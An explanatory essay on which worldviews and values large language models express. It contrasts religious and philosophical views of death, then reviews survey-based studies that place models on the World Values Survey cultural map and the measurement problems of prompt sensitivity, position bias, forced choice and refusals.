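# Whose Worldview a Language Model Reflects

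## What it means for a language model to reflect a worldview

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of human writing, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People from many philosophical, religious and cultural traditions produced this writing, and they disagree about what the world contains and how to live in it. Researchers who study a model's worldview ask which of these positions its answers express, how consistently, and why. The question of what happens to a person at death is a useful starting point because almost everyone has asked it and the traditions' answers cannot all be true.

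### Four answers about death

The essay *Naturalism* defines a naturalist as someone who takes the natural sciences to be the best guide to the world, or the only one. *The one life*, a page from an introductory course by Understanding Humanism, quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who thought it rational to suppose that "mental life ceases when bodily life ceases". Humanists concede that nobody can prove there is no afterlife, but they point to head injuries and dementia, which can alter or destroy a personality, as evidence that a person depends on a brain. So a naturalist believes that a person is a living body with activity in its brain, and that there is nothing in a person that could leave the body.

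The Catholic Church teaches that there is also a soul. The Vatican's *Dying in Christ Jesus*, a part of the Church's Catechism, describes death as the separation of soul and body, which God will reunite on the day of resurrection. The Church teaches that each person has one earthly life, and it rejects reincarnation. The Vatican's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* says that the immortal soul is judged from the moment of death, before the resurrection. This answer is true only if there is a God who judges and a soul that outlasts the body.

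Advaita Vedanta is a school of Indian philosophy whose most authoritative teacher, Śaṅkara, lived in about the eighth century. Advaitins hold that there is a single reality, *brahman*, which is pure consciousness without parts, and that each person's self is that same reality, not just something like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śaṅkara* explains the individual through Śaṅkara's comparison with a reflection in a mirror, which does not exist apart from the face it reflects. Advaitins accept death and rebirth provisionally, as part of everyday reality, but hold that ultimately no separate individual was ever born. They also hold that whoever comes to know brahman leaves the cycle of lives, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advaita Vedanta* explains.

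Theravada Buddhists, whose scriptures are in Pali, also teach rebirth, but they deny the self that is central to Advaita. Access to Insight's *Questions on Distinguishing Characteristics* gives part of an old Pali dialogue in which a king asks the monk Nagasena how anyone can be reborn if nothing passes from one life to the next. Nagasena answers that when someone lights one lamp from another, the first lamp does not pass over to the second. He says that in ultimate reality there is no soul. Another translation, *The Questions of King Milinda*, illustrates continuity within a single life with a lamp that burns all night, even though its flame in the first watch is not the same as its flame in the second. On this view, there is a series of states, each giving rise to the next, but no self that owns them.

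The king worries that if nobody crosses over from one life to the next, a wrongdoer would seem to escape the results of his deeds. Nagasena asks him to think of a man who steals mangoes and pleads that they are not the ones the owner planted. The thief is still liable because the stolen mangoes grew from the planted ones, and a later life is related to an earlier one in the same way. The king and the monk agree from the start that theft deserves punishment, as a Catholic, an Advaitin and a humanist easily could, but they disagree about who is there to be punished.

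Agreement about how to act can hide disagreement about what exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Afterlife* recounts that Plato's Socrates thought a philosopher should welcome death because it frees the souls of good people for a great afterlife. Epictetus held that we need not fear death because we will not exist once it comes. Both men advise calm about death, but at least one of them is mistaken about what a person is.

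### Worldview, metaphysics, ontology, tradition

A *worldview* is a set of assumptions about what is real, what can be known, what people are like and what matters. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) uses the word in nearly this sense. Its scheme comes from the psychologist Mark Koltko-Rivera, who sorted worldviews by beliefs about reality, human nature, knowledge and value. *Values* are the part of a worldview that concerns what is good, what people owe one another and what is worth pursuing.

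*Metaphysics* covers claims about the basic nature of reality, such as mind, self, causation, time or God. *Ontology* is the part of a metaphysics that says what kinds of things exist. Nagasena's replies include values, ontological claims and other metaphysical claims. His view that theft deserves punishment is a value. His claim that no soul can be found is ontological because it denies that a kind of thing exists. His claim that deeds in one life lead to birth in another is also metaphysical, but it is about causation and doesn't add to the kinds of things that exist.

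Two advisers with the same stated values can give different advice if they make different assumptions about reality. Lopez-Sola and colleagues imagine two equally helpful and harmless assistants that differ only in whether they take human nature to be good or selfish. A user asks whether to give another chance to someone who treated her unfairly. Even though her question isn't about metaphysics, one assistant might recommend caution and the other forgiveness.

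A *tradition* is a body of thought and practice that people hand down with its own texts, concepts and disputes. The definition includes disputes because people within a tradition disagree. After Śaṅkara, Advaitins divided over whose ignorance makes one reality look like many. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the Bhamati school located this ignorance in the individual self and the Vivarana school in brahman. Naturalists range from people who merely reject magic to physicalists, who hold that everything is physical. Members of a tradition also may not believe what it officially teaches. Understanding Humanism cites the British Social Attitudes Survey, in which nearly half of Anglicans said they probably or definitely do not believe in life after death. A model could therefore match Anglicans' survey answers but not their church's teachings, or the reverse.

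Traditions also don't correspond to countries or languages. Ancient India had Buddhists and Advaitins, as well as the Carvaka school, which denied that a body could return after it was burnt. Plato and Epictetus both taught in Greek, but they disagreed. Advaita has spread far beyond the region where it began, and English speakers can read Nagasena in translation. If a model's answers resembled those of people in India, that alone would not show which Indian tradition they resembled.

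### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It is built with deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, contrasts with programming by hand-written instructions. The model is a network of simple, connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a *weight*, and a training program adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, so that it does better on similar cases.

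A language model's training examples come from the *training corpus*, the text from which it first learns to predict the next token. Given a passage, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program compares these with the token that actually followed. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is small when *p* is close to one and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

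Suppose a corpus has many sentences beginning "After death, the soul", and 70 per cent of them continue with "lives" and 30 per cent with "perishes". A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. A model that gives them 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the proportions in the text. Real corpora are far messier, and developers choose and filter what goes into them, but the penalty is calculated the same way. It depends on which word came next, regardless of whether the sentence was true.

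The preceding text strongly affects what a language model is likely to write next. After a page of dialogue between a king and a monk, the model is likely to continue with something the monk might reply, which is very different from how it would continue a parish newsletter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that has enough nineteenth-century romantic poetry among its training examples to recognise new poems of that kind and produce more of them.

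At this stage developers have a *base model*, which only continues text and does not write as one consistent speaker. If a user types in a question, the model may answer it, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

*Post-training* turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good replies, ratings of its answers by people or other models, and written principles. *Claude's Constitution*, for example, describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic says that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes the models' behaviour, but warns that their behaviour may still depart from it. Post-training changes the model's weights and establishes a *persona*, the character that the model speaks as. For Lopez-Sola and colleagues, a persona consists mainly of assumptions about the speaker,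 such as its role and character, which leaves much about the world unsettled.

A company that builds a product on the model can add a *system prompt*, a text placed before the user's input. The company might use it to have the model act as a study assistant at a Catholic college. While the prompt is in place, it can change the persona and with it the answers, but it does not change the weights.

The last step is *sampling*, in which a separate procedure uses the network's probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers can control how often the procedure picks less likely tokens by setting a number called the temperature, *T*. The procedure raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the toy case, "perishes" appears 30 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 16 per cent of the time at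 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely word comes up every time, and "perishes" disappears from the output even though it was the continuation in 30 per cent of the text. Sampling can have the same effect on a whole view of death, which takes more than one word to express, so users may hardly ever see a minority position to which the model assigns a fair probability.

A *default answer* is what a model says when the prompt names no tradition, role or audience. A *lean* is a repeatable tendency of default answers to favour some traditions over others. Because a model samples its replies, finding a lean takes many replies rather than one.

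### Four senses of "reflects"

To say that a model reflects a tradition may mean only that the tradition appears in its training corpus. A researcher with access to the corpus could check this by searching and counting, but it would still matter who wrote the text. A corpus might contain a great deal about Advaita, most of it written by people who rejected it. Opponents of the Advaita philosopher Śaṅkara, for example, called him a *māyāvādin*, one who argues that the world is illusory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this label misrepresents his intention.

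A stronger claim is that the model can describe the tradition accurately. One can test this by asking it what Theravada Buddhists teach about death and comparing the reply with their texts, or by showing the reply to people who know those texts. A student of comparative religion can pass an examination on all four answers about death without accepting any of them, and so can a model.

Reasoning from within a tradition when asked is harder for a model than describing it. The model has to apply the tradition's own concepts to a case the old texts do not cover and reach a conclusion that adherents would recognise. For example, it might be asked whether an exact copy of a dead woman's brain would be her. An Advaitin answer would have to keep provisional reality separate from ultimate reality throughout, and a model that can list Advaita's doctrines may or may not manage that.

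Finally, a model may speak from the tradition by default. One can test this by asking "What happens when we die?" repeatedly, with nothing else in the prompt, and noting which claims the model makes in its own voice and which it attributes to other people. If it answers "Brain activity stops, and many religions hold that something continues," it is asserting that brain activity stops but only reporting the religious belief.

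A model can reflect a worldview in one of these senses but not in another. Imagine a model whose corpus includes several English translations of Nagasena's dialogue. A student asks what Theravada Buddhists teach about rebirth and gets a correct summary, including the comparison to one lamp lighting another. A bereaved father asks the same model to answer as a Theravada monk and tell him whether his daughter is still somewhere. The reply assures him that her soul has found a new body, which is kind but contradicts Nagasena, who denies that a soul passes between bodies. A third user asks what happens after death without mentioning a tradition, and the reply is that consciousness ends with the brain, followed by a line about other beliefs. Theravada Buddhism is in the corpus and the model describes it well, but the model cannot reason from it when asked to and does not use it by default. Conversely,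 a model may answer from a naturalist view by default but, when asked what naturalism is, give a caricature in which only atoms exist.

Many arguments about bias in language models confuse these senses. When a developer defends a model by citing the range of books in its corpus and a user complains that it always answers like a secular Westerner, both may be right, because the developer is using the first sense and the user the last.

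A language model can reflect a worldview without believing anything in the way a person does. Lopez-Sola and colleagues attribute a belief to a model when treating the model as if it held that belief helps to explain and predict its behaviour. Philosophers disagree about whether there is more to a model's beliefs than this, and *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) traces such disputes to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

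Three questions follow. Which traditions do a model's outputs favour when the user hasn't asked for one? Are its answers about self, mind, causation and God consistent and stable enough to amount to a metaphysics? And if the training corpus includes Nagasena, Śaṅkara, the Catechism and Russell, does that breadth show anything about which of them is right, or about which of their views is the model's own?

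## Comparing a model's survey answers with those of human populations

Researchers usually find out whose views a model's answers resemble by giving it a questionnaire that many people have already filled in. They ask the model each question repeatedly, turn its replies into a distribution over the possible answers, and calculate how far that distribution is from each human population's. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues explain that opinion surveys suit this work because experts choose the topics and word the questions carefully, and because the fixed answer options make a model's replies easy to score.

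### The World Values Survey and its map

Many of these comparisons use the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have questioned representative samples of people around the world since 1981. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, describe it as the largest non-commercial academic measure of cultural values. It covers 120 countries and territories, which together have over 90 per cent of the world's population.

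The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten items from the survey to draw a map on which each country is a point. For eight of them, respondents say how happy they are, whether they trust other people, whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is, whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified, and how proud they are of their nationality. The other two are indices that combine several answers, one about which national goals should come first and one about the qualities people want in children.

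The map's horizontal axis runs from *survival values*, which stress economic and physical security, to *self-expression values*, which include environmental protection, gender equality and tolerance of foreigners and sexual minorities. The vertical axis runs from *traditional values*, which stress religion, family and authority, to *secular values*, which are associated with greater acceptance of divorce, abortion and euthanasia.

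These axes come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of answers on which respondents differ most. People who consider God unimportant also tend to accept abortion, for example, so a single axis can summarise both answers. Each respondent gets a score on each axis, and a country's position is the average of its people's scores. Tao and colleagues rebuilt the map from 393,536 responses and found that the two axes captured 39 per cent of the variation in answers to the ten questions, so the map leaves out most of that variation.

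### From replies to a distance

Tao and colleagues began each prompt with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". They then gave the question and its numbered answers, and asked for a number without an explanation. They set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same reply every time, so they varied the prompt's opening in ten ways instead of repeating it, using phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen". Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), a replication with 88 countries, also uses ten versions of the prompt for each tone.

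Telling a model to answer as an average human being gives it a role, so its reply is not strictly a default answer. If the model followed the instruction accurately, its answers would fall near the middle of the world's population. If they fall near Finland's instead, its estimate of the average human is inaccurate. Santurkar and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models only the question when measuring their default opinions.

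Researchers can get a distribution of answers from a model in two ways. If the developer reveals the token probabilities, they can take the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on and rescale them to add up to one, as Santurkar and colleagues did. Otherwise, they can sample many replies and count how often each answer appears. To get the human distribution, *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, gives each respondent's chosen answer a probability of one and the rest zero. It then averages over respondents, with weights that correct for groups the survey reached too often or too rarely.

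Suppose the question is "How much should grown children defer to their parents?" and that a model and two imaginary countries answer as follows.

| Answer | Model | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A great deal | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2. A fair amount | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3. Not much | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4. Not at all | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Santurkar and colleagues used the *Wasserstein distance*, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Each movement is measured by multiplying the share of answers moved by the number of options it moves. Turning the model's answers into country A's requires moving 0.4 from "not much" to "a great deal", two options away, and 0.2 from "not much" to "a fair amount", one option away. The distance is 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.0.

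A formula gives the same result without any search for the cheapest moves. Let *F*(*k*) be the share of answers numbered *k* or lower. For four ordered options,

*W* = |*F*₁(1) − *F*₂(1)| + |*F*₁(2) − *F*₂(2)| + |*F*₁(3) − *F*₂(3)|

For the model and country A this is |0 − 0.4| + |0.1 − 0.7| + |0.9 − 0.9| = 1.0. For the model and country B it is |0 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.3| + |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.6. The largest possible distance with *N* options is *N* − 1, so Santurkar and colleagues define alignment on a question as

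alignment = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)

and average it over all the questions. The model's alignment is 0.67 with country A and 0.80 with country B. Country B is the closer match, even though the model rarely gives the answer that is most common there.

The Wasserstein distance depends on the order of the answer options. If everybody in a country answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "not at all". Measures that compare the options one at a time, such as the Jensen-Shannon distance, give both models the same distance from the country.

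Averages can also hide a difference. If half the people in a country answer 1 and half answer 4, the average is 2.5. A model that splits its replies evenly between 2 and 3 has the same average, although nobody in the country gave either answer. The alignment between the model and the country is only 0.67, but a question like this would not separate them on a cultural map, because positions on the map are averages.

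### The studies of 2023 and 2024

Santurkar and colleagues used 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans to compare the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 demographic groups. On most topics, the models agreed with the general public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. All 60 groups were closer to the public than any model was. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had an alignment of 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people, so it leaned towards liberals, but its distance from them was much larger than the difference between the two scores. It often put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one answer, whereas liberals disagree among themselves.

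The same researchers found that OpenAI's post-trained models matched the views of Buddhists, Muslims and Hindus less well than those of people with other religions or none. The models' political lean varied by topic, and on religion even text-davinci-003's answers were closest to those of conservatives.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the comparison to other countries. They put 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey to one Anthropic model and measured similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers to individual questions, however, could be far from those of all these populations. When asked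 to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41.2 per cent of Americans and 83.08 per cent of Russians chose it.

In their 2023 preprint *Which Humans?*, Mohammad Atari and colleagues treated ChatGPT as one more country in the World Values Survey. According to MacAndrew's *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026), they compared its answers with national averages from 94,278 people in 65 nations. ChatGPT's answers were closest to those of Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The results were much the same for later models, and when the questions were translated into Spanish.

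Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, released between May 2020 and May 2024, on the cultural map and measured their straight-line distances from 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, with an average distance of 2.42. All five models leaned towards self-expression values. They differed more on the traditional–secular axis, where GPT-4o was fairly secular and GPT-4 was close to the world average.

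They then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. This reduced GPT-4o's average distance to 1.57. The distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance for Finland grew from 0.20, when GPT-4o answered as an average human being, to 2.43. Durmus and colleagues saw a similar failure when they asked a model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9 per cent, although only about 31 per cent of Russians choose that answer. Naming a country can draw out a stereotype, so a model whose answers then move in the right direction has not necessarily learned how people there think.

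Most of these studies tested American models, which left open whether models from other countries would differ. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people in both countries, and reports that US values persist in the Chinese models.

### Models beyond every country

On 25 June 2026 *The Economist* published an analysis of 25 leading models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the United States, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Mistral in France. Its journalists asked the models World Values Survey questions in English and placed their answers on the cultural map. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti*, an Italian account of the work, reports that all but one of the models fell in the self-expression half. The exception was Talkie, whose developers trained it on texts published before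 1931. No model reflected the values of the countries of Latin America and Africa, and even Talkie was less traditional than those countries.

*The Economist* concluded that models were often more extreme than the average respondent in any country surveyed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash both scored higher on self-expression than Sweden, the highest-scoring country. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*, a Czech account, reports that OpenAI's GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country, and that DeepSeek was the most secular of all.

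Its journalists also asked about matters outside the survey, such as a meddling mother-in-law, the literary merit of Harry Potter and the status of Taiwan. xAI's Grok was the only model to deny that stricter gun control would make Americans safer, and Il Post describes Grok 4.2 as the most conservative model in the test. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Grok would not call Taiwan an independent state. Alibaba's models can thus score higher than Sweden on self-expression and still take the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, a combination that few people in Sweden or China are likely to share.

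These results undermine the simple claim that language models mirror Western populations. The earlier studies established which countries were nearest to a model, but even the nearest country can be far away. A model beyond Sweden on the map has Sweden among its closest neighbours, but it doesn't answer as Swedes do on average. The developer's nationality isn't a reliable guide to a model's position either, since Chinese and French models were in the same half of the map as American ones.

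Such a model may still hold values that some people hold. If 70 per cent of a country's people give the most tolerant answer, 10 on a ten-point scale, and the others average 4, the country's average is 8.2. A model that always answers 10 is well above that average, yet it gives the same answer as most of the country's people. It doesn't represent the other 30 per cent. Averaging people's different answers moves a country towards the middle of the map, but has less effect on a model whose answers rarely vary.

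Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, found the same pattern with a different method. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people from the survey's latest wave. The comparison covered ten values from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They measured how far apart two groups were with a form of the Wasserstein distance, which combines the gap between the groups' averages with the difference in their spread. The two human populations furthest apart were separated by 0.484, and most models were further than that from even their closest country.

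About 92 per cent of the squared distance came from the difference in averages. This is consistent with the example of the tolerant country, where unanimity alone moves the average, but also with the models expressing values that no group of people holds. Zhang and colleagues sorted the human respondents into five types. The larger commercial models came closest to the rarest type, about one in ten people, who score high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Some people therefore have values similar to these models', but they are a minority found in many countries, and a table of national averages would not reveal them. Zhang and colleagues also report that 11 of 21 representative models varied less than any national group. One person who filled in the same questionnaire repeatedly would also vary less than a nation, so this result is not very surprising.

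### Sorting by attitudes instead of countries

If no country matches a model well, researchers can still describe its attitudes without reference to countries. *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Wan, 2025) proposes a Social Worldview Taxonomy for this purpose, drawn from Cultural Theory, in which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished four outlooks on society. *Hierarchy* favours authority and settled order, *egalitarianism* favours equality and care for the vulnerable, *individualism* favours autonomy and competition, and *fatalism* holds that people can't control what happens to them.

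Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to write and check 640 statements, 160 for each of four outlooks (egalitarianism, individualism, hierarchy and fatalism), and asked 28 models to rate their agreement from 1 to 5. In each of the nine models they discuss most closely, egalitarianism averaged above 4.2. Individualism was also high, reaching 4.21 in Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Hierarchy averaged between 3.4 and 3.7. Fatalism had the lowest averages, below the midpoint of 3 in most models.

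This partly agrees with the cultural map, where models also favour equality and personal freedom. But GPT-4o, which Tao and colleagues placed very close to Finland, scored 3.69 on hierarchy, near the top of the range. Li and colleagues put it among the models that strongly favour institutional authority while keeping egalitarian concerns. The taxonomy could therefore separate two models that are close together on the map.

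The taxonomy also has weaknesses. GPT-4o wrote the statements and was one of the models that rated them. The nine models leaned towards agreement on three of the four outlooks, including hierarchy and egalitarianism, which often conflict. The scores may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to agree. The ratings also compare models only with one another, so they cannot show whether an egalitarian score of 4.5 is unusual for a person.

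The fatalism scale brings the questionnaire closer to metaphysics because it includes belief in fate, but it combines beliefs that traditions keep separate. A Theravada Buddhist may believe both that deeds in an earlier life shaped this one and that people can and should act to change what comes next. The first belief sounds fatalistic and the second is the opposite of resignation, so their average would look like indifference.

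### What value surveys leave out

A country can contain many traditions, so its average answer may not match any of them. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging hides how much a country's people disagree. Santurkar and colleagues grouped Americans by religion, which comes closer to comparing traditions. But their questions covered subjects such as guns, privacy and health, and a Buddhist's opinion on gun law is weak evidence of what Buddhists teach.

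The larger gap is that these surveys hardly cover ontology. Only one of the ten questions behind the cultural map mentions God, and respondents use it to rate how important God is, not to say whether God exists or what God is. A Catholic and an Advaitin may both rate God as very important but mean quite different things by the word. Similarly, a Theravada monk may give the same low rating as a humanist, although the monk expects to be reborn and the humanist doesn't.

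Some surveys, such as the British Social Attitudes Survey, have asked about belief in life after death, but a "yes" could mean resurrection, rebirth with a soul or rebirth without one. A model could match a population exactly on that question and still disagree with most of its members about what survives death. Similarly, a model that scored higher than Japan on the secular axis could hold either the naturalist's view of death or Nagasena's and give the same answers to the ten questions.

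## Checking that a survey score is more than noise

A position on the cultural map describes a model only if the model lands in roughly the same place when an assessor asks the questions again in a slightly different way. The assessor can check this by repeating each question, rewording it, changing the order of its options, letting the model answer freely, and counting how often it declines to answer. These checks test *reliability*, which is consistency across repeated measurements. The survey also needs *validity*, meaning that its questions measure what the assessor claims they measure. A model that replied "agree" to every statement would be perfectly reliable, but its replies would not show what it thought of any of them.

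### Asking again

An assessor can sample many replies to a question or build a single reply from the most likely token at every step. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested how much this choice affects the result. Using both methods, he put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models in English, German and Czech, and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. In some runs the models gave only a score, and in others they reasoned step by step before giving one.

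One of his measures rescales all answers to run from 0 to 1, squares the difference between the model's average and the country's on each question, and averages the results. On this measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. When the French company Mistral's model reasoned before answering, it was 0.022 from Americans if it sampled its replies and 0.188 if it always took the most likely token. Depending on how its tokens were chosen, the same model looked either about as close to Americans as Western countries are to one another or nearly three times as far from them as Germans are from Iranians.

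Libovický found that this measure stabilised after about 100 samples, while a measure comparing whole distributions needed several hundred. Most of the earlier studies he reviewed had used one to ten samples. Newer and larger models also vary in their answers, some much more than others. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked ten commercial models each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time to 77 per cent of the questions, and DeepSeek V4 did so for 15 per cent.

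### Changing the wording and the options

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the test to GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model, using ten prompt openings that meant nearly the same thing. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers changed in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's did on 14. For each model, the two openings with the most different results gave positions farther apart than Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's on the same chart in 2020. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter with all ten openings.

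Changes that leave a question's wording alone can also have large effects. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They varied whether the scale began with "Very important" or "Not at all important", and whether the model had to give the number of an answer or its words. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries (how far countries typically lie from their average), which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

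They found similar instability when they replaced the survey with a hiring task. The models compared 600 pairs of cover letters, with the two letters in each pair rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before the rating greatly changed some of their apparent preferences, especially between long-term and short-term outlooks, but barely changed their preferences about hierarchy.

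A model may also favour a particular letter or position regardless of the option's content. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the same slot up to 91.67 per cent of the time. The usual remedy is to ask each question with the options in every order and average the results. Suppose a model has no preference between trusting people and being careful, but picks option A ten percentage points too often. It will choose trust 60 per cent of the time when trust is option A and 40 per cent when it is option B. The average is 50 per cent, which correctly shows no preference, whereas repeating the question in one order would keep giving about 60 or 40.

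### The noise-to-signal ratio

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* combines repetition and rewording in a single number. Its researchers put the ten questions behind the cultural map to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, several small Chinese models and AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic text. To measure sampling noise they asked each question ten times with one prompt. To measure sensitivity to wording they used 30 prompts, made up of ten descriptions of the respondent in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. For a model *m* and a question *q*, the noise-to-signal ratio is

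NSR(*m*, *q*) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where each σ is a standard deviation. The first is that of the model's answers across repeats, and the second that of its answers across prompts. The third, the "signal", is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to the question.

Suppose a model rates the importance of God from 1 to 10. Across repeats, half its answers are 5 and half are 6, so each is 0.5 from the average and σ_seed is 0.5. Across prompts, half are 4 and half are 6, so σ_prompt is 1. The two kinds of noise add up to 1.5. If the models' averages have a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. If they have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is 1.5, and one answer cannot reliably distinguish this model from the group average. Adding the two kinds of noise is deliberately strict. If they are independent, it is more usual to take the square root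 of the sum of their squares, which would give ratios of 0.56 and 1.12.

Three of the 120 model-question pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the other 117 pairs (42 per cent) and above 2 in 14. The highest was 5.56, for AceGPT on whether abortion is justifiable. Larger or more expensive models were not consistently more reliable, as these six models show.

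| Model | Median ratio | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

Claude's figures are lower limits because the researchers ran it at settings that left no sampling noise to measure. The questions differed as much as the models did. Abortion had the highest median ratio, 1.38, while the index of qualities that people want in children had a median of zero. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, about the same as GPT-4o's average distance from the countries in Tao and colleagues' study. It moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

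The signal in this ratio is the spread between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer about abortion, the signal would be tiny and the ratio high, even if all their answers were far from Jordan's. A high ratio therefore means that a question can't separate one model from the others, not that a lean they share is noise. Under the neutral prompts, the ten models that the researchers could place on the map did share a lean, since all of them fell in its self-expression half.

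A model can also have a low ratio and still change its answer often. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first on 25 of the 29 other prompts. Its ratio was only 0.57 because the standard deviation was 1.23 across its own answers and 2.16 across the models' averages. Averaging over many prompts gives a steadier estimate of a model's typical answer, but someone who asks once gets the answer to one wording, which may differ from the typical one.

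### Forced choices, free answers and refusals

The Political Compass has no neutral option, and models often will not choose a side unless the prompt requires it. Röttger and colleagues found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the test had told models to pick an answer. This practice led to the forced-choice objection, which is that a side a model takes only when required to is poor evidence of what it says by default.

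When Röttger and colleagues left out the instruction to choose an option, four of their ten models never picked one, and the most compliant model picked one for only 76 per cent of the statements. They read 100 of the replies that did not count as answers. The model said it could not have an opinion in 95 of them and argued for both sides in 63, but refused outright in only six. The test does not count a balanced discussion as an answer, although it is a good way to respond to a contested question.

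They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral for free text, such as a blog post about each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so either the multiple-choice format encourages agreement or the writing task encourages disagreement. The writing prompts were more realistic than the questionnaire, but they still forced a choice by demanding a clear stance.

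Including a neutral option can change a survey's result. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between pairs of outcomes and reported that it valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle every time. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared. The ranking might still be informative about tasks that force a choice, such as allocating scarce medicine, but it misdescribes what GPT-4o says about the value of lives when it can call them equal.

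Refusals cause a different problem. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Llama3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion with all 30 prompts, and AceGPT refused to say how proud it was of its nationality, so neither model could be placed on the map. If the researchers had counted refusals as answers with no variation, these models would have looked perfectly stable on the questions they avoided. Attitudes to homosexuality, abortion and the nation are also among those that most separate countries on the map, so dropping these questions would remove much of the difference it is meant to show.

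Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make its results noisier. The same researchers first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT sometimes refused the survey's own question, "How important is God in your life?" The reworded question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the ratio fell to 0.95.

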